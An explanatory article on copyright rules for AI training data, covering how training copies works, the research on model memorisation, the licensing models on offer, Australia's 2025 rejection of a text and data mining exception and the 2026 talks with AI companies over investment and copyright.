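# Copyright rules for AI training data: how AI companies and governments negotiate them, and the dispute over Australian works

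## What training copies and which copyright rules govern it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it under copyright, including novels, news reports, textbooks and song lyrics. Developers of image, music and video generators do the same with pictures and recordings. Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights over it. The most relevant to training is the reproduction right, which is the right to copy the work or authorise someone else to copy it. The owner, called the rights holder, is often a publisher or record label rather than the author. Training involves copying on a vast scale, so governments have to decide whether an AI company needs permission for those copies, owes money for them, both, or neither.

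### From web page to finished model

A developer begins by collecting a corpus, the text the model will train on. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the usual sources. Automated crawlers download web pages, and many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Some buy licensed material. Some have used pirate libraries. For example, the Pile, a public training corpus, included Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. A company that calls its data "publicly available" may mean only that the files were on the internet.

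Developers then clean the raw text. They discard duplicates and poor pages, strip out "next" buttons and sometimes the author's name and copyright notice, convert files to other formats, and merge the results. They may also repeat documents from sources they value to give those sources more weight. Every download, transfer and conversion makes another copy, and deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. Almost no one who responded to the U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry disputed that these steps involve the reproduction right.

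Training creates more copies. The developer copies the corpus to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The model predicts each next fragment of text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each batch stays in memory only briefly, and whether it legally counts as a copy depends on how long it lasts. This rarely affects the outcome, because the developer has already made durable copies.

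The main dispute is over whether the finished weights contain copies of the training data. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Publishers answered with examples of models producing their text word for word. The researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann offered a way to reconcile the two positions. They argued that the patterns a model learns range from very abstract to very specific, and that the most specific patterns are the text itself. In a small test, Meta's Llama 3 was given the first word of Noam Chomsky's famous nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It assigned a probability of 20% to "green" and above 90% to each later word.

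How much of a book a model memorises varies enormously. Cooper and colleagues' *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Models do not memorise all of their training data, so the weights may contain the books of only some of the authors in a lawsuit.

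Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights store a text, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Researchers normally count a match as evidence only if it runs to at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper was criticising a widely noticed paper that counted five-word matches and reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Phrases that short, such as "two cups on the table", can match by chance. The criticised paper also found matches hundreds of words long. But even a long extract does not show whether anyone would use it instead of buying the book, which is a separate and important question in copyright.

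According to the U.S. Copyright Office's analysis, building a training corpus and training a model on it both engage the reproduction right, regardless of what the model retains. Copying the model's weights engages that right only if they hold a substantial amount of protected expression. If they do, a company that had no part in the training could infringe by copying them. Many chatbots also fetch articles from the web or a database while answering a question, which makes more copies and particularly worries news publishers.

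### Why the sentences belong to the author and the style does not

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, according to Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*. Suppose a novelist, Ruth Calder of Hobart, has written a crime novel set aboard an Antarctic supply ship and has kept the copyright. Copyright protects her sentences, but not the facts about pack ice, the idea of a murder at sea, or her clipped way of writing dialogue. Other writers can use those without her consent.

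AI companies and their supporters rely heavily on this distinction. They argue that a model takes mostly grammar, facts and style from Calder's book, all of which any human reader is free to use. Milicevic and Giles (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, trace the argument in Australia to a 2013 law reform report, which noted growing support for treating computer analysis as a "non-expressive" use that should not infringe. But the company copied the whole novel, including its sentences, to get at the parts nobody owns. If the model later imitates Calder's style without using her words, she will generally have no claim over the imitation, so the copying done for training may be her only source of bargaining power.

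Copying without permission can be lawful if a defence covers it. Australia and the United Kingdom have fair dealing, which requires the copying to be fair and to serve a purpose listed in the statute, such as criticism or news reporting. Copying for any other purpose falls outside fair dealing, however reasonable the purpose may be. American fair use has no closed list of purposes. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Fair use can therefore cover a technology that legislators did not foresee, but whether it does is uncertain until a court rules, and American judges are still working out how the factors apply to training. A third route is a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the rights holder's permission.

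### Six rules, from permission to free use

A legislature that wants to settle the matter can choose among several rules. The table shows what each would mean for Calder.

| Rule | Can Calder refuse? | Who sets the price? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Yes | Calder and the AI company | The company, which must find her and ask |
| Extended collective licence | Usually, by withdrawing | A collecting society and the company | Calder, if she wants to stay out |
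| Statutory licence | No | The parties, or failing agreement a tribunal | The company, which must pay, and the body that shares out the money |
| Conditional exception | Only if the law adds an opt-out | Whoever signs a deal, or the law that fixes a payment | The company first, then Calder if she objects |
| Opt-out exception | Yes, if she reserves her rights in time | Nobody, unless she opts out and then sells | Calder |
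| Unconditional exception | No | Nobody; use is free | Nobody |

Control and payment change separately down the table. Under a statutory licence, Calder cannot refuse the use but still receives a fee, while under an opt-out exception Calder can generally refuse by opting out but loses the fee.

Under a voluntary licence, a company must ask Calder for permission to use her work. She may name a price, allow one model and not the next, or not reply, which counts as a refusal. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the U.S. Copyright Office that it was unreasonable to expect a small developer to trace and contact every rights holder individually. Calder worries instead that no company will ever contact her, because the deals go to publishers with large catalogues. Meta argued that a fair royalty for any single work would be tiny anyway. The Copyright Alliance, an American rights holders' group,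 replied that low rates add up over many uses, and that a small royalty is no reason to pay nothing.

A collecting society, which licenses works and distributes royalties for many rights holders, can cut the cost of this correspondence. Copyright Agency does this for Australian writers and publishers. According to its *Collective licensing for AI*, the society extended its annual business licence in May 2025 so that staff could put licensed news articles into prompts for workplace AI tools. This use is much more limited than training a model, but members likewise choose whether to take part.

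Under an extended collective licence, the society can also license the work of people who never joined, though it normally has to show first that it represents a substantial number of rights holders in the field. If Calder is not a member, her novel is included until she withdraws it, which she can't do unless she hears about the scheme. In exchange, she may be owed money from a deal no company would have bothered to make with her alone. The law firm Thomsons says the right to withdraw preserves an author's bargaining power, but the licence is worth less to AI companies if many authors withdraw.

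Rights holders cannot withdraw from a statutory licence, also called a compulsory licence. Australia already has several, including one that lets schools copy books and one for retransmitting free-to-air broadcasts. Milicevic and Giles explain that the parties agree on a payment or the Copyright Tribunal sets it. Calder would be owed a payment each time a company used her novel, provided the body handling the money could find her. When the U.S. Copyright Office asked about the idea, it found little support on either side. Rights holders expected below-market rates, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it was essentially impossible to identify whom to pay for much of the text on the web. The Office has long been wary of such licences because rate disputes can last for years and industries come to depend on the scheme, which makes it hard to remove.

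A conditional exception lets a company use works without individual permission once it has met a set condition. An example appeared in confidential consultation documents that an Australian senator tabled in September 2026. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that one proposal would let an AI company train on any unprotected Australian material after it had made deals with enough rights companies. If Calder's publisher had signed one, she might see some money, depending on her contract. If not, the company could use her novel without paying unless she had "digitally" protected it. Even the rights companies that sign would be bargaining with an AI company that could make enough deals without them. Other versions replace the deals with a payment into a fund.

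Under an opt-out exception, which the European Union has, developers can use the novel freely unless Calder reserves her rights. Doing so takes time and technical effort but involves no fee. She must act before the crawler arrives, because a later objection does not remove her book from a model already trained on it. Supporters value the default because it lets developers without a licensing budget build models and requires nothing of authors who are happy to share.

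Under an unconditional exception, developers would have no need to bargain with Calder, who could neither refuse the use nor charge for it. In October 2025 the Australian government rejected a text and data mining exception that its Attorney-General's Department described as letting developers use creators' works "for free and without permission".

### Limits set by treaty and by place

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement both limit the exceptions countries can adopt. Under their three-step test, an exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rights holder. For training, much depends on what counts as normal exploitation. If authors ordinarily sell licences to AI companies, an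 exception that allows the same use for free cuts into an existing market. The case against the exception is weaker if no such market exists or could exist. This is one reason both sides argue so hard about whether licensing is practical.

Copyright is also territorial, so each country's law governs the copying done there. The intellectual property firm FB Rice explains in *Training AI in Australia* that when the servers are in Australia, the copying takes place there and Australian law applies. If a company copies Calder's novel onto a machine in Virginia, American law determines whether it needed her permission, even though she lives in Hobart. If it copies the same file onto a machine in Sydney, the answer may change. Stiel, Chen and Sebesfi (2025) write in *Enforcing IP against AI training across borders* that without a TDM exception, unauthorised copying for training may in most circumstances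 infringe copyright in Australia.

A company can therefore respond to a strict law by training its model in another country and selling it in the strict one. Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* lists, alongside compulsory and extended licences, a levy on supplying a generative AI model in Australia, with the proceeds redistributed. Because the levy is charged on supply, it would apply wherever the model was trained.

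### Who wants what

In Australia, many of the parties meet in the Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG), a standing government forum set up in December 2023. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*, from the Attorney-General's Department, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with News Corp Australia, the Australian Society of Authors, libraries, universities and several collecting societies.

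AI companies want broad access to material without negotiating work by work, and assurance that they will not be sued for using it. In the American consultation, technology firms and their trade groups mostly argued that training should need no licence. In Australia the question is tied to investment. Information Age relayed a report that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, had said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training there while the copyright barriers remain. Thomsons notes that smaller local developers fear a licence fee would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals who may pay nothing.

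Publishers, labels and studios care most about being able to refuse, because a buyer who can use a work without permission has little reason to pay much for it. In October 2026 the American trade body News/Media Alliance (2026) published a joint letter to the Australian Prime Minister opposing opt-outs, payments into a fund and deal quotas. The signatories argued that these would destroy a voluntary licensing market that is developing quickly. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creators and companies across the copyright industries, sent a similar letter in November.

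Individual creators broadly share that position. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) supports AI development that rests on direct and collective licensing. In *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026), the Authors Guild warned its American members that a change to Australian law would affect books from any country. Creators also worry that a deal acceptable to a publisher may leave its authors with little, and that authors would have to police an opt-out without a legal department.

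Collecting societies want licences to run through them, and any collective scheme would give them more to administer, but they disagree on the method. Screenrights, which works for the screen industry, favours extended collective licensing, partly because it would give smaller rights holders better access to the market. APRA AMCOS, the music society, wants companies to negotiate with it under existing law, and complains that no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in Australia in four years. In its *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025), Copyright Agency also asks government to buy only AI products built on legally sourced content.

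Governments want data centres and jobs, but do not want to be seen gaining them at the expense of musicians and novelists. The key principles in the tabled Australian documents included "compensation" and "control" for creators, along with certainty for everyone involved, "including AI companies".

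## The 2025 proposal for an Australian exception and its rejection

Two official bodies had recommended letting people mine copyright works for data long before ministers refused to allow it in 2025. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed an American-style fair use exception or, failing that, a new fair dealing exception. *Creators first?* (2025), by the law firm Mallesons, recounts that the commission's examples of data mining came from fields such as medicine, marketing and genomics. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, also recommended fair use in 2016. A year later the government indicated that it was not inclined to adopt that recommendation.

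Generative AI revived the question. In December 2023 the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, announced CAIRG after ministerial roundtables on copyright that year. The Attorney-General's Department first used the group to gather information. In May 2024 it sent members a questionnaire on the use of copyright works in AI systems, and Google gave them a talk on how developers train language models. In September the department asked whether any problems with the transparency of AI training needed urgent action.

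### The exception the Productivity Commission floated

The proposal that intensified the dispute came from an inquiry into Australia's weak productivity growth. In its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology*, released in August 2025, the Productivity Commission advised governments to adapt existing laws to AI and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It used copyright as a case study and listed three options: leave the law unchanged, make licensing easier, or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining.

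The exception would have covered every kind of machine analysis, including AI training, but only where the copying was fair. The Commission said this condition meant the exception would not be a "blank cheque". Under the existing exception for research or study, a court considers whether the user could have bought the work at an ordinary price and how the copying affects its market. If a publisher already sold training licences, a court applying similar factors might well find unpaid copying unfair. However, AI companies might not have known whether their copying was fair until someone sued.

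The Commission's evidence only modestly supported an exception. It cited exceptions in the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but acknowledged that Australians could already use the large AI models and would probably keep access to them without one. Developers trained those models overseas, and the Commission did not know whether an exception would bring any of that work to Australia. It thought a benefit was more plausible for smaller, specialised models built by research institutions or medical technology firms.

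The Commission asked for comments by 15 September, including on whether to limit the exception to non-commercial uses. None of its draft recommendations concerned copyright. Many people nevertheless thought the Commission had recommended the exception, but it denied this before a Senate committee, as Sinha (2025) reported in *August report didn't recommend AI copyright exemptions, Australian economic adviser says*.

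### The industry's case

Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, had argued for changing copyright rules in a speech in July. *No AI-ppetite for copyright changes* (Pash, 2025) reports his claim that these rules were stopping many AI companies from training or hosting models in Australia. He thought the country could otherwise host data centres for all of South-East Asia.

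Training and hosting raise different problems because a company that only hosts a finished model copies the model's weights, not the whole training corpus. Copyright Agency, a collecting society, said in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) that Australia did not need an exception for either purpose.

Other supporters had narrower complaints. CSIRO, the national science agency, told the Commission that its researchers could not confidently rely on the existing research exception because it was unclear how a court would apply the fairness factors to an AI project. A body representing schools on copyright wanted to build local educational tools without paying for web pages whose owners had never expected payment. An exception for non-commercial use might address both complaints without benefiting Google or OpenAI. But the publisher Wiley and the Arts Law Centre warned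 that non-commercial use would be hard to separate from commercial use, since research can lead to commercial products.

In September 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published a critique of the productivity argument, questioning whether the gains were certain enough to justify an exception (UTS 2025).

### Artists before the Senate

On 30 September 2025, musicians, authors and industry groups gave evidence to the Senate's Environment and Communications References Committee. The hearing was part of an inquiry mainly about the National Cultural Policy, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Terms of Reference*.

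The songwriter Holly Rankin, who performs as Jack River, told senators that an exception would mean "legalising the theft of Australian culture at scale". She also objected to opt-outs, which in her view set individual Australians against billion-dollar companies. The rapper Adam Briggs raised the concern that First Nations communities have protocols about who may tell certain stories, and when, which payment alone would not address. Startup Daily's *AI is ‘taking money away’ from content creators, Senate committee told* (2025) reports both musicians' comments.

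Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, argued that the licensing system already worked and that AI companies were refusing to use it. "What's missing is a phone call," he said, as quoted in The Music's *APRA AMCOS On Tech Companies & AI*.

The children's author Sally Rippin told the committee she had found 67 of her books in LibGen, a pirate library that AI companies had reportedly used. Her evidence, which appears in the Australian Society of Authors' *‘It’s not copy-charity. It’s copyright’* (2025), concerned past copying. Rejecting an Australian exception could not undo that copying, and an exception would not have legalised any of it that was done overseas. To address past copying, the Society separately proposed a mandatory code that would require any AI developer doing business in Australia to disclose the works it had used, license future ones and make ongoing payments for those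 already in its models.

The Commission's representatives admitted that it had not modelled how an exception would affect the creative economy. Before the interim report, the Commission had consulted Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the societies that collect artists' royalties. Commissioner Stephen King said it had consulted widely since then and had received more than 400 submissions on copyright.

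Senators also heard only part of the other side's case. The committee's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said OpenAI had not answered an invitation to appear, and the Tech Council reportedly said it had nobody available.

### What Rowland ruled out

On 26 October 2025, without waiting for the final report, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that the government's review of copyright law would not include a text and data mining exception (*Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). Creators' groups were delighted, and Rowland read some of their praise to Parliament the next day (Rowland 2025, *Questions without notice*).

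Rowland described the rejected proposal as a "broad" exception that would let developers use Australian works without permission or payment. The Productivity Commission's version was narrower, since it would have applied only if the use was fair. But Rowland ruled out text and data mining exceptions without qualification. Mallesons wondered how firm her refusal was, and suggested that consultation might still produce support for a more limited fair dealing exception.

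The announcement also left open whether authors would keep the right to refuse the use of their work. Rowland had ruled out use that was both unpaid and unauthorised, but a statutory licence would allow paid use without the author's consent, and the government was about to consult on one. In an *ABC Radio Interview* the next morning, Sabra Lane asked Rowland twice whether authors could keep their books out of AI training altogether, and Rowland gave no firm answer. She said that the current law offered ways to do so, that people disagreed about whether it was clear enough, and that CAIRG was looking into it. She set no deadline for legislation.

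Rowland used firmer language in 2026, when she said in a *Radio interview* that the government was "not revisiting that decision" and would not trade away rights holders' "control and payment".

Rowland gave CAIRG three tasks:

- **Licensing:** consider whether Australia needs a new paid collective licensing system for AI or should keep relying on voluntary deals.
- **AI-generated material:** explore whether to clarify or update how copyright applies to works made with AI.
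- **Enforcement:** look at cheaper ways to pursue infringement, including a small claims forum.

### The Productivity Commission's final advice

The Productivity Commission released the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology*, dated 10 December 2025, on 19 December. The report advised against changing copyright law for now. It recommended that the government spend three years monitoring licensing markets for open web material, creators' royalty incomes and foreign court rulings. If the problems remained, the government "could" then set up an independent review. The Commission promised neither a review nor an exception, although its advice is sometimes described as a three-year wait for an exception.

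The Commission's reasoning depended on how easily a developer can find the owner of a work. Books, films and recorded music usually have a publisher, studio or label that already sells licences, and the Commission thought that market was developing well and needed no new law. The owners of small websites and most user posts are harder to find. By some estimates there are more than 200 million active websites, many with no identifiable owner. Removing any one of them would barely affect a model, and the cost of finding and paying the owner can easily exceed what the page is worth. Yet Common Crawl, the free web archive, estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training text for many language models.

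This gives AI companies a real argument for an exception, but the Commission found it hard to design one that covered only the open web. A newspaper article may appear both online and in print, so an exception for web pages would also undercut the publisher's licensing business. An opt-out might protect publishers, but the Commission judged that the European Union had not yet made its version work.

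A harmful exception would also be hard to reverse, because the models already trained under it would remain even if Parliament repealed it. Changing the law might not attract developers anyway, since they also care about electricity prices and skilled workers.

If American courts require licences for most training, Australia's rules will look less strict by comparison and the case for changing them will weaken. If they allow most training for free, developers will have less reason to pay for web pages anywhere, and an Australian exception will be more useful for attracting them. The Commission, which had suggested the exception on productivity grounds, called waiting "the productivity maximising option". But waiting harms Australian creators if developers keep using their work overseas without paying.

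The record industry was pleased. ARIA (2025), its trade body, welcomed the finding that licensing markets should develop without interference.

### The consultation paper's three models

While the Commission was finishing its report, the Attorney-General's Department was consulting on licensing. After a meeting on 28 October, the Department circulated a *Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* to CAIRG members, with replies due by 11 December. According to Thomsons, the paper set out three options: keep voluntary licensing, create a statutory licence, or let collecting societies offer extended collective licences.

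#### Voluntary licensing

The department argued for keeping the current system partly because Parliament might otherwise rewrite a complicated law based on mistaken guesses about a fast-moving technology. But negotiating licences takes time and money that small developers may lack, and some copyright owners can't be found.

This option had support from both sides of the dispute. Copyright Agency said it knew of no Australian AI project that had been unable to license the text or images it needed. But most AI training takes place overseas, so few developers have had reason to ask for a licence, which weakens this evidence.

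The AIIA, a technology industry body, also backed voluntary licensing in its *Submission on the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), citing OpenAI's agreements with News Corp, the Financial Times and other publishers. These deals show that owners of large, valuable catalogues can find buyers. They are weaker evidence of a market for training rights alone, because according to the Productivity Commission, developers mainly seek deals when material is behind a paywall or when they want to reproduce it in answers. A novelist whose book is already in a pirate library can sell neither access to the text nor material that developers want to reproduce.

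The two sides also meant different things by voluntary licensing. The AIIA pointed to robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, as proof that rights holders were not powerless. The Business Council of Australia, which represents the country's largest employers, asked for voluntary deals together with simple opt-outs in its *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI*. But rights holders need to opt out only if companies may copy their work by default, and Copyright Agency was defending a system in which companies have to ask first. BSA, a software trade group, was more direct in *Australia* (2025), arguing that without an explicit exception the law might hold back AI development.

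Copyright Agency acknowledged that, under the current system, a developer has little reason to buy a licence if nobody can see what it copied and it expects to face no consequences. It mentioned an idea under discussion in France, where a court would presume that an AI company had used a work unless the company proved otherwise. Several creators' groups instead asked the Productivity Commission for compulsory disclosure. The Commission noted the industry's objection that a training dataset is a valuable trade secret, and did not recommend a disclosure rule.

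#### A statutory licence

The department thought the legal certainty of a statutory licence might give Australian developers an advantage over foreign rivals, despite the fee. Some authors who could never negotiate a deal themselves would be paid, but no author could refuse to license their work.

Australian schools already use such a licence. It lets teachers copy material from almost anywhere, even song lyrics from a pirate website, without checking who owns it. The school commits to paying a fair amount before anyone has agreed on the figure. Copyright Agency, which administers the scheme for text and images, says it costs less to run than a voluntary licence because staff do not have to track which owners have withdrawn. It also believes that this licence already covers some educational uses of AI, and that a similar one covers government uses.

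Statutory licensing has worked less well for rights holders in radio. Broadcasters have a statutory licence to play recordings, but the Copyright Act caps the fees at levels that Copyright Agency says no longer reflect current conditions. The Copyright Tribunal cannot set a fee above the cap, even if a higher fee would be fair. Rights holders could face the same problem if Parliament wrote a low rate for AI training into law.

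The AIIA opposed a statutory licence because it expected companies and rights holders to spend their energy lobbying over rates, with small developers least able to afford a long tribunal case. Copyright Agency also saw no current need for one, but asked for a say in its design if the government ever decided that the market had failed.

#### Extended collective licensing

Screenrights supported extended collective licensing after surveying its members and studying schemes overseas, and called it a compromise between easy access for developers and control for owners. The AIIA objected that this licensing would force owners into a scheme whether or not they wanted to join. Owners could withdraw, so the objection overstates the problem.

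The more practical objection was cost. Copyright Agency already licenses a lot of text and images voluntarily, and thought the extra works would not be worth the expense of administering them. The Productivity Commission similarly worried that, for the open web, a collecting society might have to keep records for hundreds of millions of websites, work out which ones a company had used and divide the money among their owners. The Commission also doubted that a paid licence would bring training to Australia if developers could use the same pages for free elsewhere.

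### AI-generated works, small claims and the 2026 Act

The consultation also covered copyright in material made with AI. Australian copyright protects original works by human authors, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a picture or article produced largely by a chatbot. The AIIA wanted official guidance confirming that people keep their copyright when they use AI as a tool and make a real creative contribution. The Business Council opposed any new rights in AI output. Copyright Agency expected the issue to arise mostly in court, when someone accused of copying a work argued that the work was not original enough to be protected.

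A small claims forum would help authors who cannot afford a full lawsuit. Mallesons notes that Australian governments have repeatedly considered one without establishing it. The department's description of CAIRG's task focused on infringement in AI outputs, so even a successful reform might do little for an author whose complaint was about training.

Parliament amended the Copyright Act in 2026 but left AI training to CAIRG. According to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*, the bill passed on 31 March. It clarified the rules for online classes and limited the remedies against people who use works whose owners they cannot find. To qualify for this limit, a user must first make a reasonably diligent search for the owner, so the limit would be of little help to a company copying millions of web pages.

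## Investment offers and the talks of 2026 between AI companies and Canberra

On 1 April 2026, the day after Parliament passed that bill, Dario Amodei met Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in Canberra and signed a memorandum of understanding with the government. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Over the next six months, Anthropic and OpenAI tied investment in Australia to how copyright law treats training, while creators' groups pressed ministers not to give way. Official documents, speeches and parliamentary submissions support much of this history, but the largest sums reported come from a senator's tip-off and newspapers' unnamed sources.

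### What Anthropic wanted in April

When Anthropic (2026) announced the memorandum, it gave most prominence to working with Australia's AI Safety Institute. It also announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, the industry minister and the assistant minister for technology, Ayres and Charlton (2026), welcomed the company's commitment that any Australian operations would follow the data-centre expectations the government had issued on 23 March. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) had prepared a brief for the two ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei*, which put encouraging Anthropic's investment first among the government's aims.

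According to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), the government repeated on the same day that it was not considering a copyright exception for text and data mining.

Amodei also met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, that April. Before the meeting, Treasury officials wrote Chalmers a briefing note, which became public in July under freedom of information law. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes the note, in which officials wrote that Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform". But Amodei told a forum in Canberra that he was not trying to change Australia's mind on copyright.

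The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic did not ask for everything the government had refused. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026), which relays the Australian Financial Review's reporting on the Treasury note, Anthropic proposed to invest US$15 billion (about A$21.6 billion). Officials wrote that its investment in developing models in Australia, and in the data centres for that work, was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". The company wanted to know what it might owe rights holders, but did not seek an outright exemption. It was particularly concerned about a "long tail" of smaller rights holders, whose works are hard to identify and license one by one.

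In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay American authors US$1.5 billion to settle a copyright dispute over pirated books, or roughly US$3,000 for each of 500,000 titles. Treasury did not accept the company's view that American fair use covers training. It told Chalmers that the law was unsettled, with an estimated 81 AI copyright lawsuits before American courts in February 2026. Officials advised him to refer Amodei to the Attorney-General's Department.

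Officials wrote the note before the meeting, so it is good evidence of what Anthropic had told them but can't show what Amodei said at the meeting. The copyright condition in the note applied to developing models, not to all of Anthropic's Australian spending. A data centre that only runs finished models, for example, is a different investment.

### Why licences might not be enough

A willing seller such as APRA AMCOS, the music collecting society, could not on its own give Anthropic the certainty it wanted. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published in The Strategist in June 2026, gives the fullest public explanation of why. It was written by the chief executive of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group.

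AI companies train their models on material from all over the world. Even if a company signed every licence on offer in Australia, copyright owners it had failed to find could still sue. It could avoid that risk by training only on easily licensed material, but then its model would not compete with the best ones. If this is right, lowering the price of any particular licence would not solve the problem.

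Supporters of a change also say that training models is worth more to Australia than running models trained elsewhere. The Good Ancestors article compares training to a fuel refinery and running models to a petrol station. It says both are useful, but only the refinery gives a country a critical place in the supply chain. The Strategist's *Australia’s copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* had made a similar case on security grounds in March 2026. It warned that defence and intelligence agencies would come to rely on models trained under conditions Australia could neither set nor check. It also claimed that no country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had a legal framework supporting such training. That claim is questionable for the United States, a member of the alliance where the leading companies already train their models.

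The companies' supporters also see some urgency. Mallesons' *Australia's next AI bottleneck* warns that AI companies are choosing sites now, and that if they pass over Australia, much of the same content will be used to train models elsewhere, probably without payment to its owners.

Good Ancestors proposed a training permit and a separate fund for creators. A company with a permit would pay a fee into general government revenue, meet the data-centre expectations and let Australian rights holders opt out. In return, copyright would not restrict its training. The permit would not let it bypass paywalls, so publishers could keep selling access to the material behind them. The fund would work like the Public Lending Right, a scheme that compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales lost to library lending.

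The article calls the permit "the opposite" of a text and data mining exception because companies would have obligations in return for it. But an author who had not opted out would lose much the same control as under an exception, since companies could copy her books without asking. Because the permit and the fund would be separate, a higher fee would not guarantee creators more money.

### The fund the companies reportedly offered

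At an AI conference in Sydney, the Tech Council's chair, Scott Farquhar, said that training AI in Australia was "impossible" under existing copyright law. The music rights organisation APRA AMCOS (2026) published a reply from its chief executive, Dean Ormston, on 3 June. Ormston denied that the law made training impossible. He also said a proposal was "doing the rounds" for a one-off fund that would end any continuing obligation to buy licences, and called it "a receipt for a robbery".

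The best-known figures come from David Pocock, an independent senator whose office received a tip in late June about an industry push for a copyright carve-out. In exchange, companies would invest at least A$50 billion in data centres and contribute to a creators' fund, supposedly worth A$350 million a year. Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws* reports that Pocock called this the "ultimate dirty deal" and told the Senate on 1 July that selling out creators would be reckless. The government rejected his claims as inaccurate and repeated that it had no plans to weaken copyright law.

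A week later the Australian Financial Review reported that Anthropic was pushing for a deal along these lines. By the newspaper's account, summarised in *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026), AI companies offered to pay into the fund every year under a subscription-type model and to invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for a text and data mining exemption. Anthropic declined to comment on the copyright negotiations. Unnamed industry and government sources told Guardian Australia that they doubted any such deal, with Anthropic or anyone else.

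The accounts disagree on the basic terms. Ormston described a single payment, while the Financial Review described an annual one. The newsletter writer Lovelace put the fund at A$350 million but did not describe that as a yearly amount. The reported terms also don't cover how the fund would divide the money. Enough people had heard about a fund that someone probably pitched one, but all the figures are uncertain.

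The idea has some merit, because a fund could pay a songwriter whom no AI company would ever approach for a licence, and nobody would need to trace her songs through a training corpus. In RMIT's *Why copyright changes could reimagine how artists are paid*, the media academic Sam Whiting said that protecting copyright still mattered, but that the debate was also a chance to rethink how artists are valued and paid. He thought artists currently had little leverage against AI companies.

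Josephine Johnston, chief executive of Copyright Agency, replied that a fund would leave creators dependent on the priorities of future governments and the "largesse" of the technology sector. Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, said AI companies should negotiate directly with the organisations whose content they wanted. Their objection is about bargaining power as much as money. People living on payments from a fund, whom Ormston called "mendicants", can only lobby for larger payments, while a publisher selling a licence can hold out for a better price.

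### The open letter and the split in Labor

Rights holders had started organising before Pocock's figures appeared. In May, 18 media and creative organisations, including News Corp, Nine, the ABC and the record industry body ARIA, signed a joint statement against any relaxation of the government's position. In early July, musicians and authors travelled to Parliament House to talk to the arts minister, Tony Burke. Their open letter had more than 7,000 signatures by 2 July, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

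The signatories wrote that AI companies had used their work without asking or paying, and called on the government not to trade away the future of creativity. They also objected to the timing, because major AI companies were preparing to list on the stock market and the signatories thought a change in the law would make creators absorb the companies' legal liability before the listings.

Leah Flanagan, who directs APRA AMCOS's programs for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists, said that many of the recordings in AI datasets carry cultural knowledge and language, and that some had never been available for commercial use "on any terms". More money would not solve this problem. She wanted First Nations communities at the centre of any response.

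APRA AMCOS, which led the campaign, argues that AI companies can already train in Australia if they pay. It has licensed radio, television, streaming and social media as each arrived, and says it is ready to do the same for AI. Ormston also noted in his June statement that major AI investments had gone to India, Malaysia and Thailand, where he said copyright laws were as strict as Australia's. This is fair evidence that strict laws do not keep all data centres away, but weaker evidence about whether they deter training, because he did not say whether the investments were for training models or running them.

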